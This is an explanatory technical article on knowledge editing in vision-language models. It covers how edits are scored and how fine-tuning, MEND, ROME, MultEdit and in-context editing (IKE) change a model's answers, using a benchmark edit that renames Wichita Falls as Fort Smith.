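# Editing facts in vision-language models: changing the weights versus using memory, retrieval and context

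## What does it mean to edit a fact in a vision-language model, and how is success scored?

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text question and writes an answer. It gets some facts wrong, and others go out of date after training. Knowledge editing aims to correct one such fact without retraining the model or disturbing its other answers. Researchers first developed it for text-only language models. *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) extended it to models that also take pictures and introduced a benchmark, MMEdit.

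Editing methods, or editors, fall into two families. Weight-modifying editors (such as fine-tuning, MEND and ROME) store the new fact by changing the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. External editors leave the parameters unchanged and add the fact at run time, from the prompt (IKE), a store of past edits (SERAC), a codebook of internal states (GRACE) or a separately trained copy of some weights (WISE). The base model is the model before any edit.

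### Where the picture enters

Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, describe the usual design as three components in sequence. A vision encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors. A connector, in the simplest case a single linear layer, maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector. It then processes the image and question vectors as one sequence and writes the answer token by token, as it would for text alone.

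In LLaVA-1.5, a common test model in editing experiments, the vision encoder has about 0.3 billion parameters and the language model about 7 billion, so most of the weights an editing method could change are in the language model.

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes adapter models, which follow the pattern above, from native models such as Gemma 3, which train on pictures and text together from the start. In cross-attention models such as Llama 3.2 Vision, extra layers inside the language model use the encoder's output directly. The best-known editing results come from models that join an existing vision encoder to an existing language model, and may not hold for the other designs.

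### One edit and six queries

An edit consists of a picture $i_e$, a question $x_e$ and a new answer $y'_e$ that should replace the base model's answer $y_e$. The base model $f$ gives $f(i_e, x_e) = y_e$, and the edited model $f'$ gives $f'(i_e, x_e) = y'_e$. Papers often write the edited model as $f$ with new parameters $\theta'$, but this notation fits external editors poorly because they leave the base model's parameters unchanged.

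The running example comes from *VLKEB* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 8,174 such edits. The picture shows Wichita Falls, Texas, which the base model recognizes. The edit requires the model to call it Fort Smith, Arkansas. The new answer is deliberately false because the model is unlikely to have had it already, so if it appears after the edit, the edit probably caused it. Someone maintaining a deployed model would instead want to replace a mistake with a true answer, and MMEdit does start from mistakes.

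| Picture | Question | Answer that counts as success | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited photograph | "Can you identify the location shown in the picture?" | Fort Smith | Reliability |
| The edited photograph | "Which city is featured in the image?" | Fort Smith | Text generality |
| Another photograph of Wichita Falls | "Can you identify the location shown in the picture?" | Fort Smith | Image generality |
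| None | "When did Prison Break season 4 come out?" | Whatever the base model answered | Text locality |
| A similar picture of a different city | "Which city straddling the state line is represented in the image?" | Whatever the base model answered | Image locality |
| The edited photograph | "In which state is the location in the image situated?" | Arkansas (Texas before the edit) | Portability |

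The table is based on edit scope, the set of queries whose answers an edit should change. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defined it for text models and included logical consequences of the edit as well as rewordings. For example, if an edit changes who is prime minister of the United Kingdom, its scope includes the question "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?" *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the same division between queries inside and outside the scope to define reliability, generalization and locality. In a vision-language model, the image can vary as well as the text, so generality and locality each have a text form and an image form.

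Reliability is the share of edits for which the edited model gives the new answer to the exact picture and question in the edit:

$$M_{\text{rel}} = \mathbb{E}_{(i_e,\,x_e,\,y'_e)\sim D_{\text{edit}}}\;\mathbb{1}\{f'(i_e, x_e) = y'_e\}$$

Here $D_{\text{edit}}$ is the set of test edits, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 when it does not. Text generality swaps the question for a reworded one. Image generality keeps the question and swaps the picture for $i_r$, drawn from the neighbourhood $N(i_e)$ of other pictures of the same thing:

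$$M_{\text{gen}}^{\text{img}} = \mathbb{E}_{(i_e,\,x_e,\,y'_e)\sim D_{\text{edit}},\; i_r\sim N(i_e)}\;\mathbb{1}\{f'(i_r, x_e) = y'_e\}$$

"The same thing" means the original city. The second photograph also shows Wichita Falls, and the model must now call it Fort Smith too. The edit therefore has to work for the city seen from several angles, not just in one image.

Locality has no correct answer built into it. It compares the edited model with the base model on pictures and questions from outside the scope, $D_{\text{loc}}$:

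$$M_{\text{loc}}^{\text{img}} = \mathbb{E}_{(i_l,\,x_l)\sim D_{\text{loc}}}\;\mathbb{1}\{f'(i_l, x_l) = f(i_l, x_l)\}$$

Text locality makes the same comparison on questions without a picture. A wrong answer counts as a success if the edit leaves it unchanged, and an edited model loses a point if it improves on an unrelated question. The base model scores 100 percent by definition because its own answers are the reference.

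The appendix by Huang and colleagues prints the old answer $y_e$ in the reliability and generality formulas, where only the new answer makes sense. The generality formula in Cheng and colleagues compares the edited model's answer with its own answer to the edit question. Taken literally, this would give full marks to an edited model that gave the same wrong answer every time. But Cheng and colleagues report a text generality of zero for the unedited models on visual questions, so they evidently scored answers against the target.

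Portability measures how often the edited model correctly answers further questions that depend on the edited fact. VLKEB builds these questions by chaining together up to four facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, one chain links an actor in a photograph to his old school, the school's city and that city's time zone. Definitions of portability vary. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses two versions. The text version tests whether a model that has learned to recognize something can recall what it looks like without a picture, and the image version asks an encyclopedic question about the picture.

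A portability score means little without the base model's score for comparison. Huang and colleagues report an average of 36.80 percent for unedited models, partly because two cities can share the same answer. Their example lists two more facts about Fort Smith, that it is in the United States and that it keeps Central Time, and both are also true of Wichita Falls. Only a question whose answer differs between the two cities, such as the one about the state, can show that the edit has carried over.

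A second problem with the same illustration is that it gives the target as "Fort Smith, Arkansas". Because the name includes the state, a model could answer the state question by copying it from the edit. The benchmark's instructions for generating questions drop the state from the answer (the entity "Denton, Texas" yields the answer "Denton"). Using "Fort Smith" alone makes the question a real test of portability, because the edit no longer contains the answer.

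Researchers use these metrics in two kinds of experiment. In single editing, they make one edit, run the queries and restore the base model before the next edit. In sequential editing, edits accumulate in the same model, and researchers test an earlier edit after a set number of later ones. VLKEB uses gaps of 10, 20, 50 and 100 edits. Sequential editing seems much closer to maintaining a deployed model, because people don't reset a deployed model after each correction.

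### How the answers get their marks

Many reported scores give partial credit, although the formulas suggest that each answer is simply right or wrong. Cheng and colleagues report reliability in two ways. Exact match requires the whole answer to agree with the target, while accuracy is the share of tokens that agree. The two scores can differ widely. After its last layer was fine-tuned, MiniGPT-4 scored 0.10 percent on exact match and 70.08 percent on token accuracy for the same visual questions.

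Much of the literature computes token accuracy under teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the evaluator appends the correct answer to the question, runs the model once, and reads off its prediction at each position of the answer. The model therefore predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than its own. Suppose the target "Fort Smith" occupies two tokens. A model that would have begun with "Wichita" gets the first token wrong, but it is then given "Fort" and may well predict "Smith", scoring 50 percent without any edit. This kind of effect probably explains why the unedited LLaVA-1.5 scored 32.4 percent on the edit questions themselves in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

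*KLOD* (2026), a paper on editing text models, describes this as the traditional protocol of EasyEdit, a widely used editing toolkit, and computes locality the same way, as the fraction of token predictions on which the edited and base models agree. The protocol makes editing methods look more reliable than they are. When *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested text models with ordinary generation instead of teacher forcing, reliability fell for every method, and most for the weak ones.

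*CRANE* (2026) describes an edit that labels a photograph of the central library of UNAM, the Mexican university, as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edited model scores almost perfectly under teacher forcing. But when it generates freely and reasons before answering, it identifies the building correctly and gives the original answer instead of the edited one. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but a reliability score near 100 percent is best taken as an upper estimate of how often a model would give the new answer when generating freely.

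### Two facts behind one answer

When the base model says that the city in the photograph is in Texas, it relies on two things. One is a link from the image to an entity: this is Wichita Falls. The other is textual knowledge about that entity: Wichita Falls is in Texas. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MC-MKE*, write the link as $(i, e)$, for image and entity, and the textual fact as $(s, r, o)$, for subject, relation and object. Joined where the entity is the subject, they give the fact a user actually sees:

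$$(i, e) \times_{e=s} (s, r, o) = (i, r, o)$$

An error in the link is a misrecognition, while an error in the textual fact is what Zhang and colleagues call a misreading. A misreading would persist even if the user typed the city's name instead of showing the picture.

The division matters because models fail at the two steps separately. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) put 1,257 questions about entities in pictures to four recent models that reason before answering. Another language model sorted the errors. Misrecognition accounted for 76.3 percent of the wrong answers. In 84.9 percent of those cases, the models answered correctly once the question named the entity, so they mostly had the textual knowledge already.

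A model that recognises an entity in a picture may still fail to recall facts about it. Venhoff and colleagues discarded every case in which a model misnamed the entity, and still found that 11 of 14 models recalled facts less well from a picture than from a name in text. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 30 percent for its underlying language model. They favour the explanation that a text model looks up facts about an entity in its early layers, at the position of the name, whereas the LLaVA models form a representation of the entity only in the middle layers, too late for that lookup. Copying early-layer outputs from the text model into the LLaVA models recovered 35 percent of the gap on average, compared with 16 percent when the outputs were copied to random positions. The link from picture to entity and the textual fact therefore depend, at least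 in part, on different stages of the computation, so an edit can change one without changing the other.

This makes it ambiguous which fact an image edit changes. A text edit names its subject. If an editor changes the completion of "Wichita Falls is in the state of" to "Arkansas", people may disagree about what else should follow, but the fact being changed is clear. An image edit supplies only the photograph, the question "In which state is this city?" and the new answer "Arkansas". The editor could produce that answer by linking the image to any city in Arkansas, or by leaving recognition alone and storing the claim that Wichita Falls is in Arkansas.

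Zhang and colleagues show how the wrong choice of edit can go unnoticed. In their example, a model mistakes a picture of the footballer Lionel Messi for one of Alexis Mac Allister, and so says that the man plays for Liverpool. Storing "Mac Allister plays for Inter Miami" corrects the answer about the picture, but the model still mistakes Messi for Mac Allister and now also has a false fact about Mac Allister.

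Asking for the name, as the Fort Smith edit does, removes only some of this ambiguity. The model can come to link the photograph with Fort Smith, as intended, or it can still treat the photograph as Wichita Falls and attach the name "Fort Smith" to that city. Wu and colleagues found signs of the second outcome with MEND, SERAC, IKE and fine-tuning of the language model. When asked in text alone for the original entity's full name, models edited with these methods often gave the new entity's name. Fine-tuning only the vision side did not raise the rate of such answers.

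A model that has taken the shortcut can pass five of the six queries in the table. It outputs "Fort Smith" for both photographs and both wordings, and its answers about the television series and the other city can stay unchanged. It fails only the question about the state, where its answer, "Texas", is still based on Wichita Falls. It would have passed all six if the portability question had been about the time zone, because Fort Smith and Wichita Falls are in the same one.

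## How do fine-tuning, MEND and ROME write a new fact into the weights?

Fine-tuning and MEND can use the Fort Smith edit's photograph, question and new answer as they are. Fine-tuning takes ordinary training steps on this one example. MEND computes a single training step, then reshapes it with a separately trained network. ROME solves an equation for the change to one matrix, but it needs a subject named in words, so it must be adapted to work with a photograph.

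### Fine-tuning

The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative log-probability of the new answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y'_e \mid i_e, x_e) = -\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y'_{e,t}\mid i_e, x_e, y'_{e,<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $t$ counts the tokens of the answer. Suppose the base model gives "Fort" a probability of 1 percent and gives "Smith" 90 percent after "Fort". The loss is then about 4.7, nearly all of it from the first token. An optimizer computes the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with a small change in each weight. It then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used fine-tuning as a baseline on text models and stopped at a loss of 0.03, which for a one-token answer means a probability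 of 97 percent.

This loss doesn't measure how the model responds to other pictures or questions, so a model that answers "Fort Smith" to every photograph has just as low a loss as one that has changed its answer about a single city. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which introduced MEND, describes the usual result as overfitting, which hurts both locality and generality.

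One remedy is to limit each weight to a small change. On GPT-2 XL, a text model with 1.5 billion parameters, Meng and colleagues found that this limit reduced unwanted changes to related facts, but the new fact carried over to fewer reworded prompts. After plain fine-tuning of one layer, the model ranked the new answer above the old one on 87.9 percent of reworded prompts, but it still preferred the old answer for only 40.4 percent of neighbouring subjects, where the old answer was correct. With the limit, the two figures were 48.7 and 70.3 percent. Another remedy adds a penalty for changed predictions on other inputs, which requires access to training data at the time of the edit.

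The person making the edit must also choose which weights to train. Cheng and colleagues used BLIP-2, a vision-language model built on the language model OPT, and trained either OPT's last layer or the Q-Former, the small transformer that serves as BLIP-2's connector. *MedMKEB* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of edits to medical image questions, also compares tuning the language model with tuning the connector.

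LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer numbers and can go in any of these places. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction $BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, and the layer uses $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 8$, it trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The loss is the same as before, so LoRA limits the form of the change but doesn't specify which answers should stay the same. LoRA counts as a weight-modifying editor even when the software keeps $A$ and $B$ in a separate file, because $BA$ can be added to $W$ after training.

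### MEND

MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) uses a regularity in the gradient. Take a layer that multiplies an input vector $u$ by a weight matrix $W$. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, a vector that records how the loss would respond to a change in each output. For one token, the gradient with respect to the whole matrix is the outer product of the two:

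$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \delta\, u^{\top}$$

Each entry of this matrix is one number from $\delta$ times one number from $u$. If $\delta = (1, -1)$ and $u = (2, 1)$, the rows are $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$. A 4,096-by-4,096 gradient for one token is therefore fully determined by 8,192 numbers. With several tokens, the gradient is the sum of one such matrix per token.

The same formula shows how a training step on one input affects others. A step of size $\alpha$ replaces $W$ with $W - \alpha\,\delta u^{\top}$. For another input $u'$, the layer's output changes by $-\alpha\,\delta\,(u^{\top}u')$, in proportion to the dot product of $u$ and $u'$. If a photograph of another city produces a similar input at this layer, the layer's output for that photograph moves in the same direction as its output for Wichita Falls.

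MEND trains a small network to alter both factors. The network takes $u$ and $\delta$ and returns new vectors $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$, and the edited matrix is

$$\tilde W = W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^{\top}$$

with a learned step size $\alpha$ for each layer. Changing $\tilde u$ alters which inputs respond to the edit, and changing $\tilde\delta$ alters how the output moves when they do. Working on the factors is also what makes the method affordable. According to Mitchell and colleagues, even a plain linear map from the full gradient of a $d$-by-$d$ matrix to a one-product update would need $2d^3$ parameters, with $d$ around 10,000 in some models.

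The network gets its training before anyone requests the Fort Smith edit, from a set of other edits. Each training step draws an edit $(x_e, y_e)$, an equivalent query $(x'_e, y'_e)$ that should give the same new fact (here $y'_e$ is the answer to the equivalent query), and an unrelated input $x_{\text{loc}}$. The procedure applies the edit, obtains edited parameters $\tilde\theta$, and computes two losses:

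$$L_e = -\log p_{\tilde\theta}(y'_e \mid x'_e), \qquad L_{\text{loc}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big)$$

The edit loss, $L_e$, is small when the edit carries over to the equivalent query. The locality loss, $L_{\text{loc}}$, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the edited model's probabilities are from the base model's on the unrelated input. It is zero only when both models assign the same probabilities to every possible answer. The total loss is $0.1\,L_e + L_{\text{loc}}$. Training adjusts only the editing network, and the base model's weights don't change until a real edit is applied.

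Mitchell and colleagues initialise the network to return its inputs unchanged, so that its edits start out as ordinary fine-tuning and improve with training. Without this initialisation, edit success on a text-generation task with a small GPT-2 model fell from 0.86 to 0.27.

For image edits, the training set must include pictures. The equivalent query might be a rewording of "Can you identify the location shown in the picture?", and the unrelated input can be a question about a different, unrelated photograph. Cheng and colleagues apply the KL constraint to picture questions as well as text questions. This probably explains much of why MEND's image locality on BLIP-2 is 96.65 percent, compared with 3.06 percent for fine-tuning the last layer.

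The protection covers only inputs like the examples, and a randomly drawn unrelated input is seldom a close neighbour of the edit. In one failure that Mitchell and colleagues report, a text model edited to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico also named him as vice president. When Meng and colleagues used MEND to insert the false fact that Pierre Curie worked in medicine into GPT-2 XL, the model also called the physicist Robert Millikan a medical scientist. MEND is also limited when edits accumulate, because its editing network was trained on gradients from the original weights and each edit moves the model away from them.

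### ROME

Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) partly to test a hypothesis about where text models store facts. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. The MLP computes an intermediate vector $k$, then multiplies it by a second matrix $W$. ROME treats $W$ as a store that takes a key $k$, which identifies a subject, and returns a value $Wk$, which encodes what the model recalls about that subject.

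To find the layers where this recall happens, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model receives the prompt as it is, and the experimenter records every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model tends to lose the answer "Seattle".
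3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter copies one internal state back from the clean run and checks how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.47 percent. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token gave a peak recovery of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for only the attention outputs. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts as the model processes the end of the name.

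ROME edits text facts, so the running example becomes the prompt "Wichita Falls is in the state of", which should now continue with "Arkansas". ROME first runs the model on several short random texts that end in "Wichita Falls" and averages the MLP's keys at the last token to get $k$. To find the new value $v$, it freezes all weights and optimizes the MLP's output at that token until the model predicts "Arkansas". A penalty keeps predictions for "Wichita Falls is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats Wichita Falls as a city. Finally, ROME changes $W$ so that it maps $k$ to $v$.

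That step has an exact solution. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in the store, let the columns of $V$ be their values, and let $C = KK^{\top}$. The new matrix $W'$ should satisfy $W'k = v$ and otherwise disturb the stored pairs as little as possible, in the sense of least squares. The old matrix, taken as the best fit to the stored pairs, satisfies $WC = VK^{\top}$. The constrained solution satisfies $W'C = VK^{\top} + Lk^{\top}$ for some vector $L$. Subtracting one from the other gives $(W' - W)C = Lk^{\top}$, and therefore

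$$W' = W + L\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}, \qquad L = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes the weights by adding a single outer product, which is a matrix of rank one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this rank-one form to identify the edited layer.

#### How much of the edit reaches a neighbour

Multiplying the change by another key $k_2$ shows what happens to a subject that nobody meant to edit:

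$$(W' - W)\,k_2 = (v - Wk)\;\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k_2}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

The neighbour's output moves in the same direction as the edited subject's, scaled by the fraction on the right. If $C$ is the identity matrix and both keys have length one, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the keys. If that cosine is 0.8, the neighbour's output changes by 80 percent as much as the edited subject's.

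Two-number vectors are enough to follow this by hand. Let the first number of a value stand for "Texas" and the second for "Arkansas". Wichita Falls has the key $k = (1, 0)$, and another Texas city has $k_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, at cosine 0.8. The matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

returns $(1, 0)$, pure Texas, for both. The edit asks for $v = (0, 1)$ at $k$. With $C$ set to the identity, $L = (-1, 1)$ and

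$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1/3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output for Wichita Falls is now $(0, 1)$, as requested. The output for the other city has also moved most of the way to Arkansas, to $(0.2, 0.8)$, although no one requested that change.

Suppose the store already holds the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Then $C$ has rows $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, and $C^{-1}k = (1, -1)$. This vector has zero overlap with $(1, 1)$, so the edit doesn't change the value stored under that key. The other Texas city, whose key points in nearly the same direction as $(1, 1)$, has an overlap of $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$ and returns $(0.8, 0.2)$, so the leakage has fallen from 80 to 20 percent. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shifts the update away from directions that many existing keys share and towards those that distinguish the edited key.

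In practice nobody has the list of stored keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys collected by running the model over Wikipedia articles, using every token, not only names. The correction therefore minimises total disturbance over ordinary text but does not guarantee protection for any particular neighbour. A city that seldom appears in the sample gets little protection, and the correction could even increase leakage between some pairs of keys.

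Results on text suggest that ROME works fairly well. Meng and colleagues tested subjects close to the edited one, such as other sights in Paris after an edit to the Eiffel Tower, because they expected unintended changes to be worst there. Unedited GPT-2 XL ranked the correct answer higher for 78.1 percent of these neighbours. ROME edits lowered this to 75.4 percent, and on the larger GPT-J from 83.0 to 78.9 percent. The new answer also outranked the old one on 96.4 percent of reworded prompts in GPT-2 XL. But ROME edits one fact at a time and only in one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" as it was.

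### Closed-form edits when the subject is a picture

ROME takes its key at the last token of a name, but the photograph edit has no name. The model receives the city as image vectors (576 of them in LLaVA), and the question mentions only "the location". One could take the key at the end of that phrase, but the phrase is the same for every photograph, so the key can distinguish Wichita Falls from another city only if attention has already moved the relevant information from the image to that position. Venhoff and colleagues found that LLaVA models form a representation of the entity only in their middle layers, which suggests that a key from an early layer may not contain it. The Wikipedia estimate of $C$ is also doubtful here, because keys from prompts with pictures may be distributed quite differently from keys in plain text.

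Benchmarks have mostly left ROME out. Cheng and colleagues omit it from their main results, and Huang and colleagues omit it from their results for Qwen-VL. Xu and colleagues describe ROME among earlier methods but leave it out of their table of single edits to three general-purpose models. That table covers fine-tuning, IKE, SERAC, MEND and Knowledge Editor, an older method that, like MEND, trains a network to predict weight changes.

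Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, adapted the approach to images. They first had to change the tracing, because adding noise to hundreds of image vectors damaged the model so much that restoring a few states no longer recovered the answer. They left the image unchanged and replaced the words that refer to it. In "Which city is this building located in?", they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", which makes the image irrelevant, and then copied states back from the clean run.

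With this method, the important MLPs in LLaVA-7B were in layers 1 to 4, whereas in the underlying language model, tested on text versions of the same questions, they were in layers 4 to 7. Information from the picture reached the phrase mainly through roughly the last 36 image vectors, in the first attention layer.

Their editor, MultEdit, takes its key at the last token of the phrase "this building", in one of those early layers. As in ROME, an optimizer then finds a value $z^*$ that makes the model give the right answer. The new matrix comes from

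$$W' = \arg\min_{M}\; \|Mk - z^*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|M - W\|^2$$

where $M$ ranges over possible matrices, $W$ is the matrix before the edit and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving away from it. Solving this gives

$$W' = W + \frac{(z^* - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{\lambda + k^{\top}k}$$

This formula has no $C$, so a neighbour at cosine 0.8 still receives 80 percent of the change that the edited key receives, as in the identity case above. The penalty $\lambda$ only shrinks the whole change. This could matter more for pictures than for names, because buildings in different photographs can both be called "this building" and may well have similar keys.

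Basu and colleagues tried MultEdit on about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly. The average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and was 0.76 when the questions were reworded. For questions about rare landmarks, it reached 0.83, and was 0.79 with rewording. Accuracy on unrelated picture questions fell by about 1.5 percent in both cases, less than after fine-tuning.

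These results are good, but the evidence is limited. The edits were compared only with two versions of fine-tuning. The generalization test reworded the question but kept the same photograph, so it doesn't show whether a correction made on one picture of a building holds for another picture of the same building. The unrelated questions came from general collections about everyday scenes and film directors, which makes them a weak test for leakage. Leakage should be greatest when someone asks the same question about a similar building.

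The scores also give less support for choosing early layers than they appear to. Copying early states back after a word swap might partly restore the original question as well as the knowledge needed to answer it. Basu and colleagues offer more direct support, reporting that edits worked better in early layers than in middle or late ones. For text models, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports in its subtitle "surprising differences" between causal localization and editing, so a causal trace alone is weak grounds for choosing a layer.

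### Editing the language side or the vision side

Fine-tuning and MEND can edit any weights that have a gradient, so either can edit the connector instead of the language model. Cheng and colleagues compared these two options using MEND on BLIP-2. Reliability was 99.4 percent for edits to the language model and 65.2 percent for edits to the Q-Former, the connector that they call the vision module. The comparison does not cover edits to the image encoder.

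They offer two reasons. First, the last layers of the language model act directly on the output, while a change to the connector alters only the input, which must still pass through the whole language model. Second, they suggest that factual knowledge may sit in separate parameters for each modality, with most of it in the much larger language model.

The first reason is plausible for a method that makes a single step, because the step rests on a gradient computed at the current weights, and many layers can make that a poor guide to the final answer. Fine-tuning takes many steps and can correct itself on the way. If connectors were hard to edit in general, fine-tuning them should also fail, and it mostly does not:

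| Study and model | Part trained | Reliability | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, BLIP-2 | Last language-model layer | 57.97 | 21.67 | 3.06 |
| Cheng and colleagues, BLIP-2 | Connector | 60.98 | 100.0 | 8.47 |
| Xu and colleagues, BLIP-2 | Language model | 100.0 | 57.63 | 14.40 |
| Xu and colleagues, BLIP-2 | Connector | 99.09 | 100.0 | 4.88 |
| Xu and colleagues, LLaVA | Language model | 97.54 | 71.23 | 18.84 |
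| Xu and colleagues, LLaVA | Connector | 99.07 | 100.0 | 12.17 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen-VL | Language model | 96.26 | 70.33 | 35.46 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen-VL | Vision side | 100.0 | 100.0 | 14.52 |

The two sites are about equally reliable within each pair of rows. Results differ much more between studies. Fine-tuning BLIP-2 scored around 60 percent in Cheng and colleagues' study and almost 100 percent in Xu and colleagues' study. The studies used different questions and probably different training settings. Settings as well as architecture could therefore contribute to a 34-point gap for one method on one model.

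Text locality is 100 percent by design, because a question without a picture never passes through the connector. Image locality is more informative, and it is lower for the connector or vision side in three of the four pairs. Every picture there goes through the same small set of weights, so a change made for Wichita Falls affects the vectors for every other photograph.

Vision-side edits can also generalize less well to other images. On Qwen-VL, Huang and colleagues report image generality of 61.87 percent after tuning the vision side, compared with 95.21 percent after tuning the language model. On mPLUG-Owl2, another vision-language model, the figures are 82.31 percent for the vision side and 99.31 percent for the language model. The medical edits don't show this gap, perhaps because scans of the same condition resemble each other more than photographs of a city do.

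Despite these costs, the vision side is the natural place to correct a misrecognition. Wu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning there left no sign of the renaming shortcut is consistent with this. But changing the connector won't correct a wrong textual fact, such as that Fort Smith is in Oklahoma, when someone types the question without a picture.

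## How do IKE, SERAC, GRACE and WISE change the answer while leaving the base weights alone?

An external editor only adds something to the base model at run time, so removing the addition restores the base model exactly. The hard part is deciding which queries should get the new fact. In a vision-language model, that decision may depend on the picture, the wording of the question, or both.

All four methods began as editors for text models, and their original designs make no provision for pictures.

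### IKE: the new fact goes into the prompt

IKE (in-context knowledge editing) relies on in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, place the new fact just before the user's question and put worked examples, called demonstrations, in front of it. Each demonstration contains a new fact of its own, a question, and the answer that the model should give. There are three kinds:

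- A copy demonstration repeats the question from its new fact and gives the new answer.
- An update demonstration rewords that question and still gives the new answer.
- A retain demonstration asks about something unrelated and gives the original answer.

With one demonstration of each kind, in that order, a prompt for the Fort Smith edit could look like this (the demonstrations are only illustrations):

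```
New Fact: What university is featured in the image? Rice University
Prompt: What university is featured in the image? Rice University

New Fact: Which bridge is shown in the picture? Tower Bridge
Prompt: What is the name of the bridge in the image? Tower Bridge

New Fact: Which river is seen in the photograph? The Danube
Prompt: What is the capital of Japan? Tokyo

New Fact: Can you identify the location shown in the picture? Fort Smith
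Prompt: Which city is featured in the image?
```

The model continues the last line, ideally with "Fort Smith". A weight edit changes the parameters $\theta$ in $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. IKE keeps $\theta$ and computes $p_\theta(y \mid C, f, x)$, where $C$ is the set of demonstrations, $f$ the new fact and $x$ the question.

The real prompt has 32 demonstrations, drawn from a training set of other edits. A pretrained sentence encoder turns each edit's question, old answer and new answer into a single vector. IKE picks the 32 edits whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the new edit's vector and puts the most similar last, next to the new fact.

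The demonstrations matter more than one might expect. Zheng and colleagues tested variants of the prompt on the text model GPT-J, scoring how often the new answer outranked the old one on reworded prompts, and how often the old answer stayed ahead for neighbouring subjects that should not change:

| Prompt | Reworded prompts | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| New fact alone | 91.0 | 37.9 |
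| New fact with 32 demonstrations | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| Without copy demonstrations | 96.9 | 73.9 |
| Without update demonstrations | 73.8 | 83.4 |
| Without retain demonstrations | 99.8 | 11.5 |
| Demonstrations chosen at random | 95.8 | 45.0 |

Given only the new fact, the model tends to repeat the new answer whether or not it fits the question. This tendency is even stronger when the demonstrations include no retain examples, because repeating the new answer is correct in every remaining example. Copy demonstrations make little difference, presumably because the model can already copy. Shuffling the demonstrations also has little effect.

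IKE has no separate mechanism for deciding whether an edit applies to a query. In these tests the new fact precedes every query, including unrelated ones, and the model has to work out from the prompt when to ignore it. Larger models did this better. The score on neighbouring subjects rose from 72.0 with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to 85.1 with OPT-175B, and the score on reworded prompts rose from 85.1 to 98.8.

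Later work keeps the three kinds of demonstration but tries to choose them better. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) selects the retain demonstrations separately for each case. It describes an edit where IKE failed on both the original query and the reworded one, and suggests this was likely because IKE's retain demonstrations mixed questions about languages with questions about places. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the prompt in terms of copy, update and retain.

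#### IKE with pictures

For VLKEB, Huang and colleagues kept IKE almost unchanged. A small text encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, retrieves 32 demonstrations by comparing the text of the edits, and the new fact is a line of text like the one above.

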